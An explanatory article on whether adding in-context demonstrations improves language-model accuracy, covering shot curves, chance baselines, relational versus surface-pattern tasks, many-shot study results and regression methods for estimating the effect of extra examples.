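# Do more in-context examples make language models more accurate, and why do the gains often fail on abstract tasks?

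## What an in-context example is, and what counts as an abstract task

A language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces, and most users never change them afterwards. Users can still get the model to do a new task by writing a few solved examples into the prompt, the text the model receives, followed by an unsolved one. Doing a task from such examples, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. People use it to translate, classify documents, answer questions and solve puzzles. Adding more examples improves accuracy on many tasks, but it often helps little or not at all when the task depends on an abstract relation between items, such as whether two of them are the same.

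### A prompt with four demonstrations

The prompt below is complete.

```
heart, circle, square, square, heart, oval, heart → heart
triangle, triangle, oval, hexagon, circle, triangle, oval → triangle
square, circle, heart, circle, oval, hexagon, circle → circle
oval, hexagon, triangle, triangle, hexagon, hexagon, square → hexagon
square, heart, oval, oval, square, triangle, square →
```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, which pairs an input of seven shape names with its correct output. The last line is the query, a new input whose output the model must supply. The model receives these five lines and no statement of the rule. A scorer compares the model's continuation of the last line with the right answer, which here is "square" because square fills three of the seven places and no other shape fills more than two. This example follows the format of *TwinICL*, a set of shape-sequence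 tests by Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026), who sent the demonstrations to some models as a series of separate messages and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a single message.

Researchers also call a demonstration a shot, so this is a 4-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations and relies on an instruction. A few-shot prompt has roughly 1 to 20 demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands. A shot curve plots accuracy on the same task against the number of shots, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16.

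The height of such a curve means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing, for example 50% with two equally common answers. For the prompt above, the chance level depends on what the guesser knows. Someone who picks at random from a vocabulary of twelve shape names will be right about 8% of the time. Someone who has noticed only that the answer is always a word from the input, and who copies one of the query's seven words at random, will be right 43% of the time, because the correct word fills three of the seven places. A model's accuracy could therefore rise from 8% to 43% over the first few demonstrations without the model having found the rule.

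A second yardstick is the majority-answer baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Suppose the question is whether two particular shapes in the sequence match, and the test designer draws every shape at random from the twelve. The two will match one time in twelve, so a model that always answers "different" will score about 92%. Making the two answers equally common lowers the baseline to 50%.

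### Where the expectation of steady gains came from

The idea that more demonstrations mean more accuracy goes back largely to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 on over two dozen language datasets with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as its input limit allowed, typically 10 to 100. The paper called this last setting "few-shot". In its showcase task, removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and more steeply in larger models. The paper reported the same general trend for most of the tasks it studied. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. Its overall score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, improved steadily up to 32 examples per task, the most that would reliably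 fit.

Brown and colleagues had already reported exceptions in 2020. On the Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several, and they saw no clear in-context learning. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, no better than chance, and none of the prompt rewordings they tried produced a strong result. They suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences or snippets.

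"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that more examples were "usually but not always better". Where a dataset allowed it, the researchers therefore tried several numbers of examples on a separate portion of the data, then used the best one on the test. The resulting scores can show that examples help, but not whether accuracy peaked early and then fell as more were added. GPT-3 is now too old for its scores to be a guide to current systems, but the idea that accuracy rises steadily with more examples has persisted.

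### Surface patterns and relations

We can keep the same five sequences of shapes and change the question that determines the answers. In the prompt above, that question was "which shape appears most often?" Now it is "are the third and fourth shapes the same?", with the made-up word "foo" for yes and "bar" for no. The third and fourth shapes in the demonstrations are square and square, oval and hexagon, heart and circle, and triangle and triangle, so the four outputs become foo, bar, bar, foo. The query has an oval in both places, so the right answer is foo.

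The frequency question is a perceptual pattern task, meaning its answer can be read from surface features. Counting the words is enough, and the answer is one of the words counted. ("Perceptual" is a borrowed term, since a text model processes words rather than images.) The matching question is an abstract relational task, meaning its answer depends on a relation between items, whatever the items are. Word counts cannot determine that answer. For example, swapping the fourth and fifth shapes in the first sequence gives heart, circle, square, heart, square, oval, heart. The counts stay the same, but the answer changes from foo to bar. The third shape alone cannot determine the answer either, because it is a square in both versions.

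The four demonstrations do not determine the relational rule. They also fit the rule "foo if the third shape has only straight sides", which holds for the square and the triangle, fails for the oval and the heart, and would give the wrong answer to the query. A fifth demonstration with two ovals in the middle would rule it out. Each new example should eliminate some of the rival rules, which is the commonsense reason to expect accuracy to rise with more examples on relational tasks too.

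Psychologists used this distinction long before language models existed. Young and Wasserman, in *Stimulus Control in Complex Visual Arrays*, contrast perceptual categories, such as birds, whose members look alike, with abstract ones, where the response must depend on relations among a group of stimuli. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, propose the criterion that a perceptual concept such as "cup" can apply to a single object, while a relational concept such as "similar" needs at least two.

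The standard tests come from David Premack's 1983 work on primate reasoning. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (Puebla and Bowers, 2024) adapted them for image-processing networks. In match-to-sample, the subject picks the item identical to a sample, so A goes with A and not with B. In the same-different task, the subject labels a pair of items as same or different. In relational match-to-sample, the sample is a pair, and the subject must choose the pair that shows the same relation: AA goes with DD and not with BC, although AA and DD have no item in common. Fewer species pass each successive test, and children pass each one at a later age than the one before.

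### Why the boundary is one of degree

Even counting hearts involves treating one heart as the same as another. Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, distinguish two ways a task can involve sameness. A procedure such as "store x, seek x" finds a match by comparing features and needs no mental symbol that means "same". Relational match-to-sample needs one, because sameness is what the two pairs have in common. By that standard, the frequency question requires little more than matching, whereas in the other task the word "foo" has to stand for the relation.

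A question can also sound relational and still yield to a surface statistic. Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons to peck one button when sixteen icons on a screen were all the same and another when they were all different. The birds reached 83% on the training icons and 71% on icons they had never seen, which looks like a grasp of sameness. A later part of Young and Wasserman's chapter, *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination*, proposes something simpler: the birds were responding to variety. Its measure of variety is entropy,

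H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of the icons that are of type a. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones an entropy of 4, but two different icons reach only 1. A bird that has learned to tell 0 from 4 should therefore take two different icons for "same", and the pigeons consistently did. Across three experiments, entropy accounted for 85% of the variance that came from the type of display. The habit is not peculiar to pigeons, as Wasserman and Young, in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, report that baboons and human adults use entropy too.

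The same is true of the shape sequences. "Are all seven shapes the same?" is worded as a question about a relation, but a check for variety answers it. When a sequence has only two shapes, variety shows exactly whether they match, because the entropy is 0 if they do and 1 if they don't. Variety is nearly useless for telling whether the third and fourth of seven shapes match, and the swap described above left it unchanged. So the same relation can be easy or hard to detect from surface features, depending on what surrounds the two items.

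A small vocabulary can also let a model answer without using the relation. Twelve shape names allow only twelve matching pairs, and a many-shot prompt could show all of them, so the model could just look up the pair. To test whether it uses the relation, the experimenter has to query it with shapes that don't appear in the demonstrations.

### Hard, unfamiliar, or shown as an image

Abstract tasks are not always harder than concrete ones. Finding the most frequent word among a thousand is laborious but not abstract, since it only requires counting. Kroupin and Carey gave relational match-to-sample to 601 American adults without any feedback, and the adults chose the relational match on 96% of trials. Yet in an earlier experiment by Castro and Wasserman, which Kroupin and Carey cite, 52% of college students failed to learn to press one button for two identical pictures and another for two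 different ones, even after 48 trials with feedback. The test that fewer species pass was apparently the easier of the two for adults. Kroupin and Carey suggest that a matching format prompts people to compare, and that the students' richer pictures led them to form overcomplicated theories. The two-button task is also close in form to the foo/bar prompt, and the students who failed it surely had the concept "same".

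Unfamiliarity is another, separate source of difficulty. In the frequency prompt, the answer is a word already in the input, while in the relational prompt it is an arbitrary label whose meaning the model has to work out. A drop in accuracy from the first to the second might come from the labels alone. An experimenter can check this by replacing foo and bar with "same" and "different", which leaves the relation equally abstract. Replacing the shape names with nonsense words would make the frequency task unfamiliar without making it relational.

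A model that receives drawings also has to recognise the shapes before it can count or compare them, whatever the rule is. Xue and colleagues present every problem both in words and as images so that they can measure the effect of this extra step separately.

### Two questions

A shot curve with the right baseline shows whether a given model becomes more accurate on a given task as examples are added. But a flat curve doesn't show why the model failed. To answer the foo/bar query, a model has to identify the shapes, locate the third and fourth, recognize whether they match, work out from the demonstrations that this match determines the output, and attach the right label to it. Failure at any of these steps can leave accuracy at 50% and produce the same flat curve.

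Kroupin and Carey sort the explanations for failures by animals and young children along similar lines. A subject may be unable to form the concept of sameness, or may lack the working memory or inhibition to use it. It may be able to form the concept but not yet have had the experience that produces it, or it may have the concept but fail to infer that it is relevant. To show that this last explanation matters, they used a modified matching task on which adults made the relational choice only about half the time. Eight practice trials of matching by number or by size raised that share, while practice at matching by colour or by identity did not. The adults already understood "same" and the practice involved no matching of relations, so the practice changed which feature they thought was relevant.

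Language models may well fail for different reasons than people do, but their accuracy can also rise without the examples having taught them the relation, and it can stay flat even when they represent the relation well. One way to test whether a model can apply the relation is to state the rule in the prompt. The model then no longer has to infer the rule, but every other step remains. If it now answers correctly, it could already apply the relation but had failed to infer it from the examples.

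## How accuracy changes with more examples on everyday tasks

GPT-3 could accept about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input. By early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept a million. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used this larger limit to measure how performance changed with many more examples, up to 8,192 in one case, on eleven tasks including translation, summarising, planning and mathematics.

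Their many-shot prompts beat their few-shot prompts on all eleven tasks. The gains ranged from 5 points on news summaries to 36 on a number puzzle, in which the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each digit whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. These comparisons somewhat favour the long prompts, because the researchers reported whichever long prompt scored best on each task. On a set of reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Hard, they also swapped the human-written solutions in the short prompt for solutions the model had written.

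Performance often peaked before the longest prompt, though translation from English into Kurdish and Bemba improved almost steadily up to 997 sentence pairs. On a 0-to-100 scale of how much the output shares words and letter sequences with a human translation, Kurdish rose from 39.5 with one example to 44.0, and Bemba rose by 15 points according to the paper's text or 19 according to its chart. Summaries of XSum, a collection of news articles, were best at 50 examples and then got worse, and some contained invented dates and times although the summaries in the prompt had none. The same XSum examples kept improving the model's summaries of a second collection, XLSum. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy peaked at about 125 worked solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was also lower at 250 examples than at 125, but that drop may be noise because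 the test had only 198 questions.

Agarwal and colleagues could not fully explain the declines. They found that the probability the model assigned to the reference solutions had not fallen, even where it was getting more problems wrong.

On a planning task that involves moving packages between cities by truck and plane, two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro responded differently to more examples. The original version improved up to about 10 examples and then levelled off, while the April 2024 version rose from 42% to 62% accuracy over the whole range. A curve of accuracy against number of examples therefore describes one model on one task, and both of these versions are now more than two years old.

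### Curves that rise and curves that level off

Translation still shows the clearest gains from more examples. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on ten languages with little written material online, using up to 1,000 sentence pairs. With randomly chosen pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score for translation out of English was 34.4 at 5 examples, 37.5 at 50, 40.2 at 250 and 41.7 at 1,000, or about one point per doubling. The score kept rising, but additional examples helped less and less. The average gain per example was about 34 times smaller between 250 and 1,000 examples than between 5 and 50.

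Gains varied widely around the average. Going from 5 to 1,000 examples raised scores by 19.6 points for Oro, a Nigerian language, but only 2.5 for Mauritian Creole. Translation into English improved much less, and sometimes scored best with 250 or 500 examples rather than 1,000. Smaller models may not follow the trend. Lu and colleagues report that in Salim, Carlin and colleagues' *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), models such as Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with larger prompts.

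Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the number needed. When a keyword search picked the pairs whose English side best matched each query, 50 examples did as well as 250 random ones. At 1,000 examples, the advantage had almost vanished because the pool contained only 1,012 pairs, so both methods used nearly all of them.

In other cases, accuracy rises steeply and then levels off as examples are added. Dil, Arodz and McInnes (2026), in *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification*, gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights, research abstracts about gut bacteria and mental health. For each query, the model had to name the relation between two marked items in the text, choosing from a fixed list that included "located in" and "administered". A search program supplied the most similar labelled passages as examples, and the model answered with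 its reasoning mode off.

The main score was macro F1. For any one relation, precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall R is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the relations, 15 of them here, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. It was 0.105 with no examples, 0.607 with 5, 0.767 with 10, 0.877 with 25 and 0.892 with 35, and then stayed between 0.896 and 0.905 up to 60. Repeated runs of the same prompt length differed by 0.02 to 0.03 (one standard deviation), so the small differences beyond 25 examples mean little. The plateau is also an average. At 35 examples the model's F1 was 0.985 for "part of" and only 0.616 for "change abundance".

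The same model levelled off much lower on DDI-2013, a collection of sentences about drug interactions. Its macro F1 was 0.351 with no examples, 0.546 with 10 and 0.548 with 25. A far smaller network trained on the full training set reached 0.842, so the labels are learnable. Dil and colleagues point out that these labels record how a sentence discusses an interaction (for instance, as an effect, a mechanism or advice) and that the annotators' guidelines set the boundaries between them. They suggest that a few examples can show a model the list of labels but cannot show it where those boundaries are.

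On BioRED, another of their collections, ten examples raised macro F1 from 0.349 to 0.383 but lowered micro F1, which pools all the cases and here equals accuracy, from 0.496 to 0.419. More than half of the cases are labeled "Association". With examples in the prompt, the model spread its answers more evenly across the possible labels, which helped on the rare relations but hurt more on the common one.

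### Curves that fall or stay flat

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, tested nine datasets with 4 to 128 examples and found that tasks with long, open-ended answers gained more consistently than classification tasks. They extended four of the datasets to 1,024 examples. When Qwen2.5-72B was given randomly chosen examples, increasing the number from 128 to 1,024 improved accuracy on two open-ended tasks, from 36.7% to 42.1% for breaking a question into steps (Break) and from 38.2% to 52.7% for turning a request into a calendar command (SMCalFlow). The same increase reduced accuracy on two multiple-choice tasks, from 86.6% to 77.6% for picking the likely ending of a short scene (HellaSwag) and from 61.6% to 55.1% for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Another table in the paper gives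 58.2% for MNLI at 128 examples, which would make that drop about half as large.

On MNLI, the choice of examples mattered more than their number. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that picks examples that would pull a small model's training in the same direction as the full dataset. With 128 examples chosen this way, Qwen2.5-72B scored 77.3%, almost 16 points higher than with a prompt of the same length made of randomly chosen examples, and 22 points higher than with a random prompt eight times as long.

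Adding examples can also reduce accuracy on practical classification tasks. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had models classify software requirements as functional or non-functional, and some models did worse once the prompt contained too many examples. Researchers often attribute such drops to the length of the prompt.

The best example of accuracy staying nearly flat as examples are added comes from tables of data. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict one column of a table from the others, for instance whether a customer will leave. Each demonstration was a row with its answer. The researchers removed the column names and rescaled the numbers so that the models had to rely on the rows rather than on what they already knew about customers. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent.

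| Examples | o3-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| 64 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 57.2 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| 512 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, gained 1.8 points from 504 additional examples and was slightly more accurate with 64 examples than with 512. GPT-5-mini gained 4.7 points. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, gained 18.6 points from the same increase in examples. The examples therefore contained a lot of information that the two OpenAI models did not use.

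MachineLearningLM is Qwen-2.5-7B after further training on about three million artificial tables, none of them from the test. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, and it gained 16.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the original model. A modest amount of training in learning from long lists of rows removed most of the gap to the random forest. Examples in a prompt may therefore convey a task even when adding more of them does not improve a model's accuracy.

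The average accuracy of o3-mini stays flat partly because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Between 32 and 512 examples, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.6% on the customer data but fell from 61.2% to 58.4% on a task of locating a device indoors from radio signals. The random forest improved on both tasks.

### Learning the answer format and learning to answer

An in-context example shows the model the expected answer format as well as a correct answer. A model that could already do the task but answered in the wrong format will therefore seem to learn a lot from one example.

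In Lu and colleagues' study, the first example helped much more with Tamazight than with Oro. Tamazight has its own script, Tifinagh, but with no examples Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it in Latin letters and scored close to zero. One example switched the model to the right script and raised the score by 24.6 points, and the next 999 added 11.0. Oro uses Latin letters with accents. The first example added 4.1 points and the next 999 added 25.2, most of which must have come from learning more of the language. A native speaker who rated translations of a single Oro sentence gave 0 out of 100 to the versions made with 1 and 10 examples, although they looked like Oro, and 60 to the version made with 250.

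More examples did not reliably improve news classification in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026), which had five models sort 200 articles into four topics with between 0 and 8 examples. The macro F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 0.525 to 0.865 with one example. A single article can illustrate only one of the four topics, so it can hardly have taught the model to tell them apart, and Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model mainly learned how to phrase its reply. With 8 examples, its score fell to 0.553. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, scored highest with no examples.

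Those falls should be interpreted cautiously. The scoring program first failed to read 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies at five examples. A corrected version cut this to 2% and raised the score from 0.256 to 0.785. The researchers attributed the failures to labels embedded in a sentence, but the code printed in the paper would have found those labels. They also cut every reply off after 20 tokens, which could remove the label from a wordy answer. Prompts with one, two or three examples necessarily left at least one topic without an example, which may be part of the reason the 70B model did worst at two examples and partly recovered at five.

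The biomedical study allows a proper calculation, because Dil and colleagues counted the answers that were not on the list of permitted relations. With no examples there were 39 of them in 20,227 cases, and with 35 examples there were none. Accuracy meanwhile went from 12% with no examples to 87% with 25. Repairing 39 invalid answers could have added at most 0.2 of a point, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing better among valid labels. (At 60 examples the count was back up to 16, with no visible effect on the score.)

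The model could have learned to choose better labels without reading the abstract, however. Before it saw any examples, it was less accurate than always answering "is a", which would have been right 24% of the time. It was using permitted labels, but not in the way the annotators used them. Once the annotators' usage is known, the labels are unusually easy to apply, because 42 of the 45 combinations of item types in the data, such as a drug and a disease, allow only one relation. The examples could therefore have taught the model which label goes with which types, and this would raise accuracy just as much as understanding the sentences. A model can also copy the label of a very similar passage, and the search program was supplying such passages.

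Learning what a label stands for is therefore separate from learning the form of the answer and how to judge each case. Agarwal and colleagues isolated it with sentences from financial news that Gemini had to mark as negative, neutral or positive. They replaced the three labels with A, B and C, or rotated them so that "neutral" stood for negative, "positive" for neutral and "negative" for positive. With few examples, accuracy was far below its level with the ordinary labels, but with up to 2,048 it came close to that level. Gemini could recognise the sentiment from the start and needed the examples to learn which label stood for which sentiment. In the shape-matching prompt, a model likewise has to learn what foo and bar stand for, in addition to the relation itself.

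Tasks with many labels also need many examples to show them all. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort questions into 50 fine categories. Adding examples similar to the query stopped helping after 50, while adding random ones kept improving accuracy, especially between 150 and 200. If the 50 categories were equally common, 50 random examples would miss about 18 of them and 200 would miss about one, so showing the model more of the categories could be enough to produce this late rise.

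Learning the answer format may help explain why open-ended tasks gain more consistently. Zhang and colleagues let the models produce only the permitted options on their classification tasks, so more examples could not raise accuracy there by improving the formatting. The open-ended tasks had no such restriction. A correct SMCalFlow answer is a command in a special notation, with terms like "FindEventWrapperWithDefaults" that the model has to reproduce exactly, and learning that notation is a large part of the task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the steadier gains to the longer answers, which carry more information and leave more room for improvement. Both explanations could be true, but under either one, the gains provide little evidence about whether more examples improve a model's judgement when the answer is a single word.

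### What "reliably" can mean

Most of the evidence supports the weakest version of the claim that more examples reliably help, which is that they help on average over a set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the average over their nine datasets rose with the number of examples up to 128, and the ten-language translation average rose up to 1,000 examples. But an average can rise even when scores fall on many of the tasks. On the four datasets that they tested with up to 1,024 examples, the mean score with random examples rose from 55.8 to 56.9, although two of the four got worse, one of them by 9 points. If they had included one more multiple-choice task, the mean could easily have fallen.

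Adding examples doesn't raise accuracy on every task, as results on XSum, MNLI and HellaSwag show. Accuracy on the same task can also rise for one model and level off for another. Anyone using a model for a particular task therefore has to try several prompt lengths on separate data, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3.

In the strictest sense, "more examples improve accuracy" means that each added example helps. None of these studies tests that directly, because they add several examples or several hundred at a time. Agarwal and colleagues came closest by keeping the examples from shorter prompts in the longer ones, so that changes in the score came from the added examples and not from a new random selection. The effect of a single example would be very hard to measure anyway. With the longest translation prompts, one more sentence pair adds about 0.002 of a point, much less than the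 variation between random prompts. Even the total gain from adding several examples can be too small to detect reliably. GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 on the news articles rose from 0.845 with no examples to 0.897 with 8, but a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in eight. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that they would have needed at least 700 articles, instead of 200, to have a good chance of confirming a gain of that size.

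## Estimating the effect of extra examples with logistic and mixed-effects models

Suppose increasing the number of demonstrations from 2 to 16 raises a model's accuracy on a pattern task but barely changes it on a relational one. This is weaker evidence than it appears that extra demonstrations help less with abstract tasks, because both changes are estimated from a limited number of queries and the gap between them is more uncertain than either. A regression can estimate the two changes and the gap together.

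### From right and wrong answers to log-odds

Each answer is either right or wrong, so the regression has to predict the probability of a right answer. Ordinary linear regression fits a straight line, which can predict probabilities above 100%. For example, a line that rises from 60% at 2 shots to 80% at 16, with the same gain per doubling, reaches 100% at 128 shots and then exceeds it. Ordinary regression also assumes the same scatter at every accuracy level, but right/wrong results scatter most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%.

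Logistic regression avoids both problems. It is one of the generalised linear models (GLMs), which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend for pass/fail tests of AI systems. The analyst assumes each answer has a probability p of being right and fits the straight line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), also written logit(p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 95% has 2.94. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the line can keep rising without predicting more than 100%.

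With k for the number of shots, the regression is

logit P(correct) = b₀ + b₁ log₂(1 + k) + b₂A + b₃A log₂(1 + k),

where A is 0 for the pattern task and 1 for the abstract one. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, and adding 1 to k makes room for the zero-shot prompt, since 0 has no logarithm. The steps from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and 15 shots all count as equal, because 1 + k doubles each time.

For the pattern task, b₀ is the log-odds of a correct answer with no demonstrations, and b₁ is the increase in log-odds with each doubling of 1 + k. The abstract task's starting log-odds differ from b₀ by b₂, and its slope is b₁ + b₃. The difference between the slopes, b₃, is called an interaction, and a negative value means that extra demonstrations help less on the abstract task. A negative b₂ doesn't show this, because an abstract task can be harder at every shot count and still improve just as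 fast. Raising e to the power of a coefficient turns it into an odds ratio. If b₁ is 0.39, each doubling multiplies the odds of a correct answer on the pattern task by about 1.5.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Each of the four accuracies comes from 100 separate queries, and the chance level is 50% on both tasks.

| Task | 2 shots | 16 shots | Change in log-odds | Standard error | 95% interval |
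|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 60% | 80% | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.35 to 1.61 |
| Relational | 50% | 52% | 0.08 | 0.28 | −0.47 to 0.63 |
| Difference | | | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.06 to 1.74 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment with new queries. For a change in log-odds, it is the square root of the sum of 1/(number right) and 1/(number wrong) over the two cells. For the pattern task, this gives √(1/60 + 1/40 + 1/80 + 1/20) = 0.32. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives z. By convention, a result is "significant" if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if the true effect were zero.

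The z value is 3.0 for the pattern task, 0.3 for the relational task, and 2.1 for the difference between them. In the equation, b₁ is 0.39 and b₃ is −0.36. These data give moderate evidence that the two tasks' slopes differ.

The interval for the relational slope runs from −0.47 to 0.63, so the results do not show that the slope is zero. From a start of 50%, those limits mean a fall to 38% or a rise to about 65%. A non-significant slope from 100 queries is therefore compatible with a gain that most users would care about. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50% to 60% would require about 385 queries at each shot count. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares accuracy on sentence types that the training did and did not cover. It correctly describes finding no reliable difference as "no evidence for imperfect generalization",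 which is a weaker claim than perfect generalization.

A significant change on one task and a non-significant change on another do not show that the two changes differ. Suppose accuracy on the relational task had risen from 50% to 60%. Its z would be 1.4, still not significant, while the pattern task's would remain 3.0. But the difference between the two changes would be 0.58 with a standard error of 0.43, a z of only 1.3, so we would have no good reason to think the slopes differ.

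*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) compared prompts that grouped related demonstrations together with prompts that mixed them with others. On tasks that followed a simple rule, grouping raised Llama 2's accuracy from 83.0% to 93.9% and GPT-3.5's from 78.8% to 96.3%, but only Llama 2's gain was statistically significant. It would be a mistake to conclude from significance alone that grouping helps Llama 2 and not GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5 had the larger gain and only 80 answers in each condition, against about 600 for Llama 2.

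### Percentage points, log-odds and guessing

In the table, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the pattern task and by 2 on the relational task. The difference of 18 points has a standard error of 9.5, so z is 1.9, just short of significance. The difference is significant when the same 400 answers are analyzed in log-odds.

The choice of scale can reverse which task appears to gain more. A rise from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 90% to 95%, but smaller in log-odds (0.41 against 0.75). Both comparisons are accurate, because the first task gains twice as many correct answers as the second, while the second halves its errors. Relational tasks often start near chance and pattern tasks often start high, so a finding that one "gains less" may depend on the scale. But if accuracy truly rises on one task and stays flat on the other, the difference appears on both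 scales, because no change in accuracy means no change in log-odds.

Guessing complicates the estimate further. Extended back to zero shots, the line for the pattern task predicts an accuracy of 45%, worse than tossing a coin. The usual correction is

P = c + (1 − c) logistic(x),

where c is the chance level, x is the right-hand side of the regression and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns it back into a probability. The formula describes a model that either knows the answer, with probability logistic(x), or guesses. As x falls, accuracy approaches c instead of zero.

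With c at 50%, an accuracy of 60% means that the model solves 20% of the items without guessing, and 80% means that it solves 60%. The pattern task's change in log-odds grows from 0.98 to 1.79, but its standard error also grows, from 0.32 to 0.70, because the correction attributes part of the observed accuracy to guessing. The relational task's change has no finite estimate, because an observed accuracy of exactly 50% corresponds to solving no items without guessing, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The correction is therefore least informative when the model's accuracy is close to chance.

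The right value of c can also be uncertain. For the most-frequent-shape prompt, it is 8% or 43%, depending on whether the guesser knows to copy a word from the query. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% is a gain of 1.02 in log-odds with the lower value and 1.47 with the higher. If a model learns from the demonstrations to copy a query word, c rises with k, and using a fixed value would wrongly attribute the resulting gain to learning the rule.

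### What else varies: queries, demonstrations, models and tasks

The worked example has 400 separate queries. Real experiments usually put the same queries to several models at several shot counts, often with the same demonstrations, so the answers are not independent. A mixed-effects model handles this with extra terms, called random effects. Writing x for log₂(1 + k), the full regression becomes

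logit P = b₀ + b₁x + b₂A + b₃Ax + u(query) + v(demonstration set) + w(model) + s(task) + r(task)·x.

Each query has its own u, each demonstration set its own v, and so on. The regression treats these values as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the width of each distribution. The terms u, v, w and s are random intercepts, which raise or lower accuracy regardless of shot count. The last term is a random slope, which lets extra shots help more on some tasks than on others.

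The intercept for queries accounts for some queries being hard whatever the prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six language models on the same 1,497 exam questions. With a random intercept only for the subject of the question, the standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding an intercept for each question reduced it to 1.30, because this removed from the comparison the differences in difficulty that all six models faced. Comparing shot counts on shared queries brings the same benefit.

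The intercept for demonstration sets accounts for the chance that a particular set is unusually helpful or unhelpful. If all 100 queries follow the same 16 demonstrations, the experiment samples 100 queries but only one demonstration set. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) repeated a test with six different subsets of demonstrations and found that the effect of the choice of subset depended on the language model.

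Layout and wording can matter as much as the examples themselves. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on easy science questions. With no examples, it scored 88% under each of four instruction wordings. With two solved examples written into the prompt, it scored between 75% and 78% under three wordings and 37% under the fourth. When the same two examples were laid out as earlier chat turns, it scored about 89%. The estimated effect of two examples ranged from −52 to +1 percentage points, and an experiment with only one layout and one wording would have missed this variation. An analyst can add a random effect for wording, just as for demonstration sets.

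*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies an older term, the fixed-effect fallacy, to conclusions that ignore such variation. If someone asks a model to count items in thousands of random lists but always uses the same wording, the results measure its success with that wording and don't show how it would do with another.

Whether to treat language models as random effects depends on the claim. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats queries and prompt wordings as random because the researchers want results that hold for others of the same kind, but treats models as fixed because people choose them deliberately. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three models rated language learners' replies. The reliability of their combined score was 0.93 if they stood for language models in general, but 0.98 if the claim was only about those three. For shot curves, a random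 intercept for each model is often not enough. Models differed widely in how much they gained from extra rows of tabular data, so the slope for the number of shots should also vary by model.

The random slope for tasks matters most when testing whether extra examples help less on abstract tasks. The z of 2.1 in the worked example applies only to one pattern task and one relational task. If the true change between 2 and 16 shots varies among tasks of each kind with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the difference of 0.90 has a standard error of √(0.43² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.83 as an estimate of the difference between the two kinds, and z falls to 1.1. Even infinitely many queries on the same two tasks would only reduce the standard error to 0.71 and raise z to 1.3. Ten tasks of each kind, with the same 100 queries per cell and the same average difference, would give a z of 3.4.

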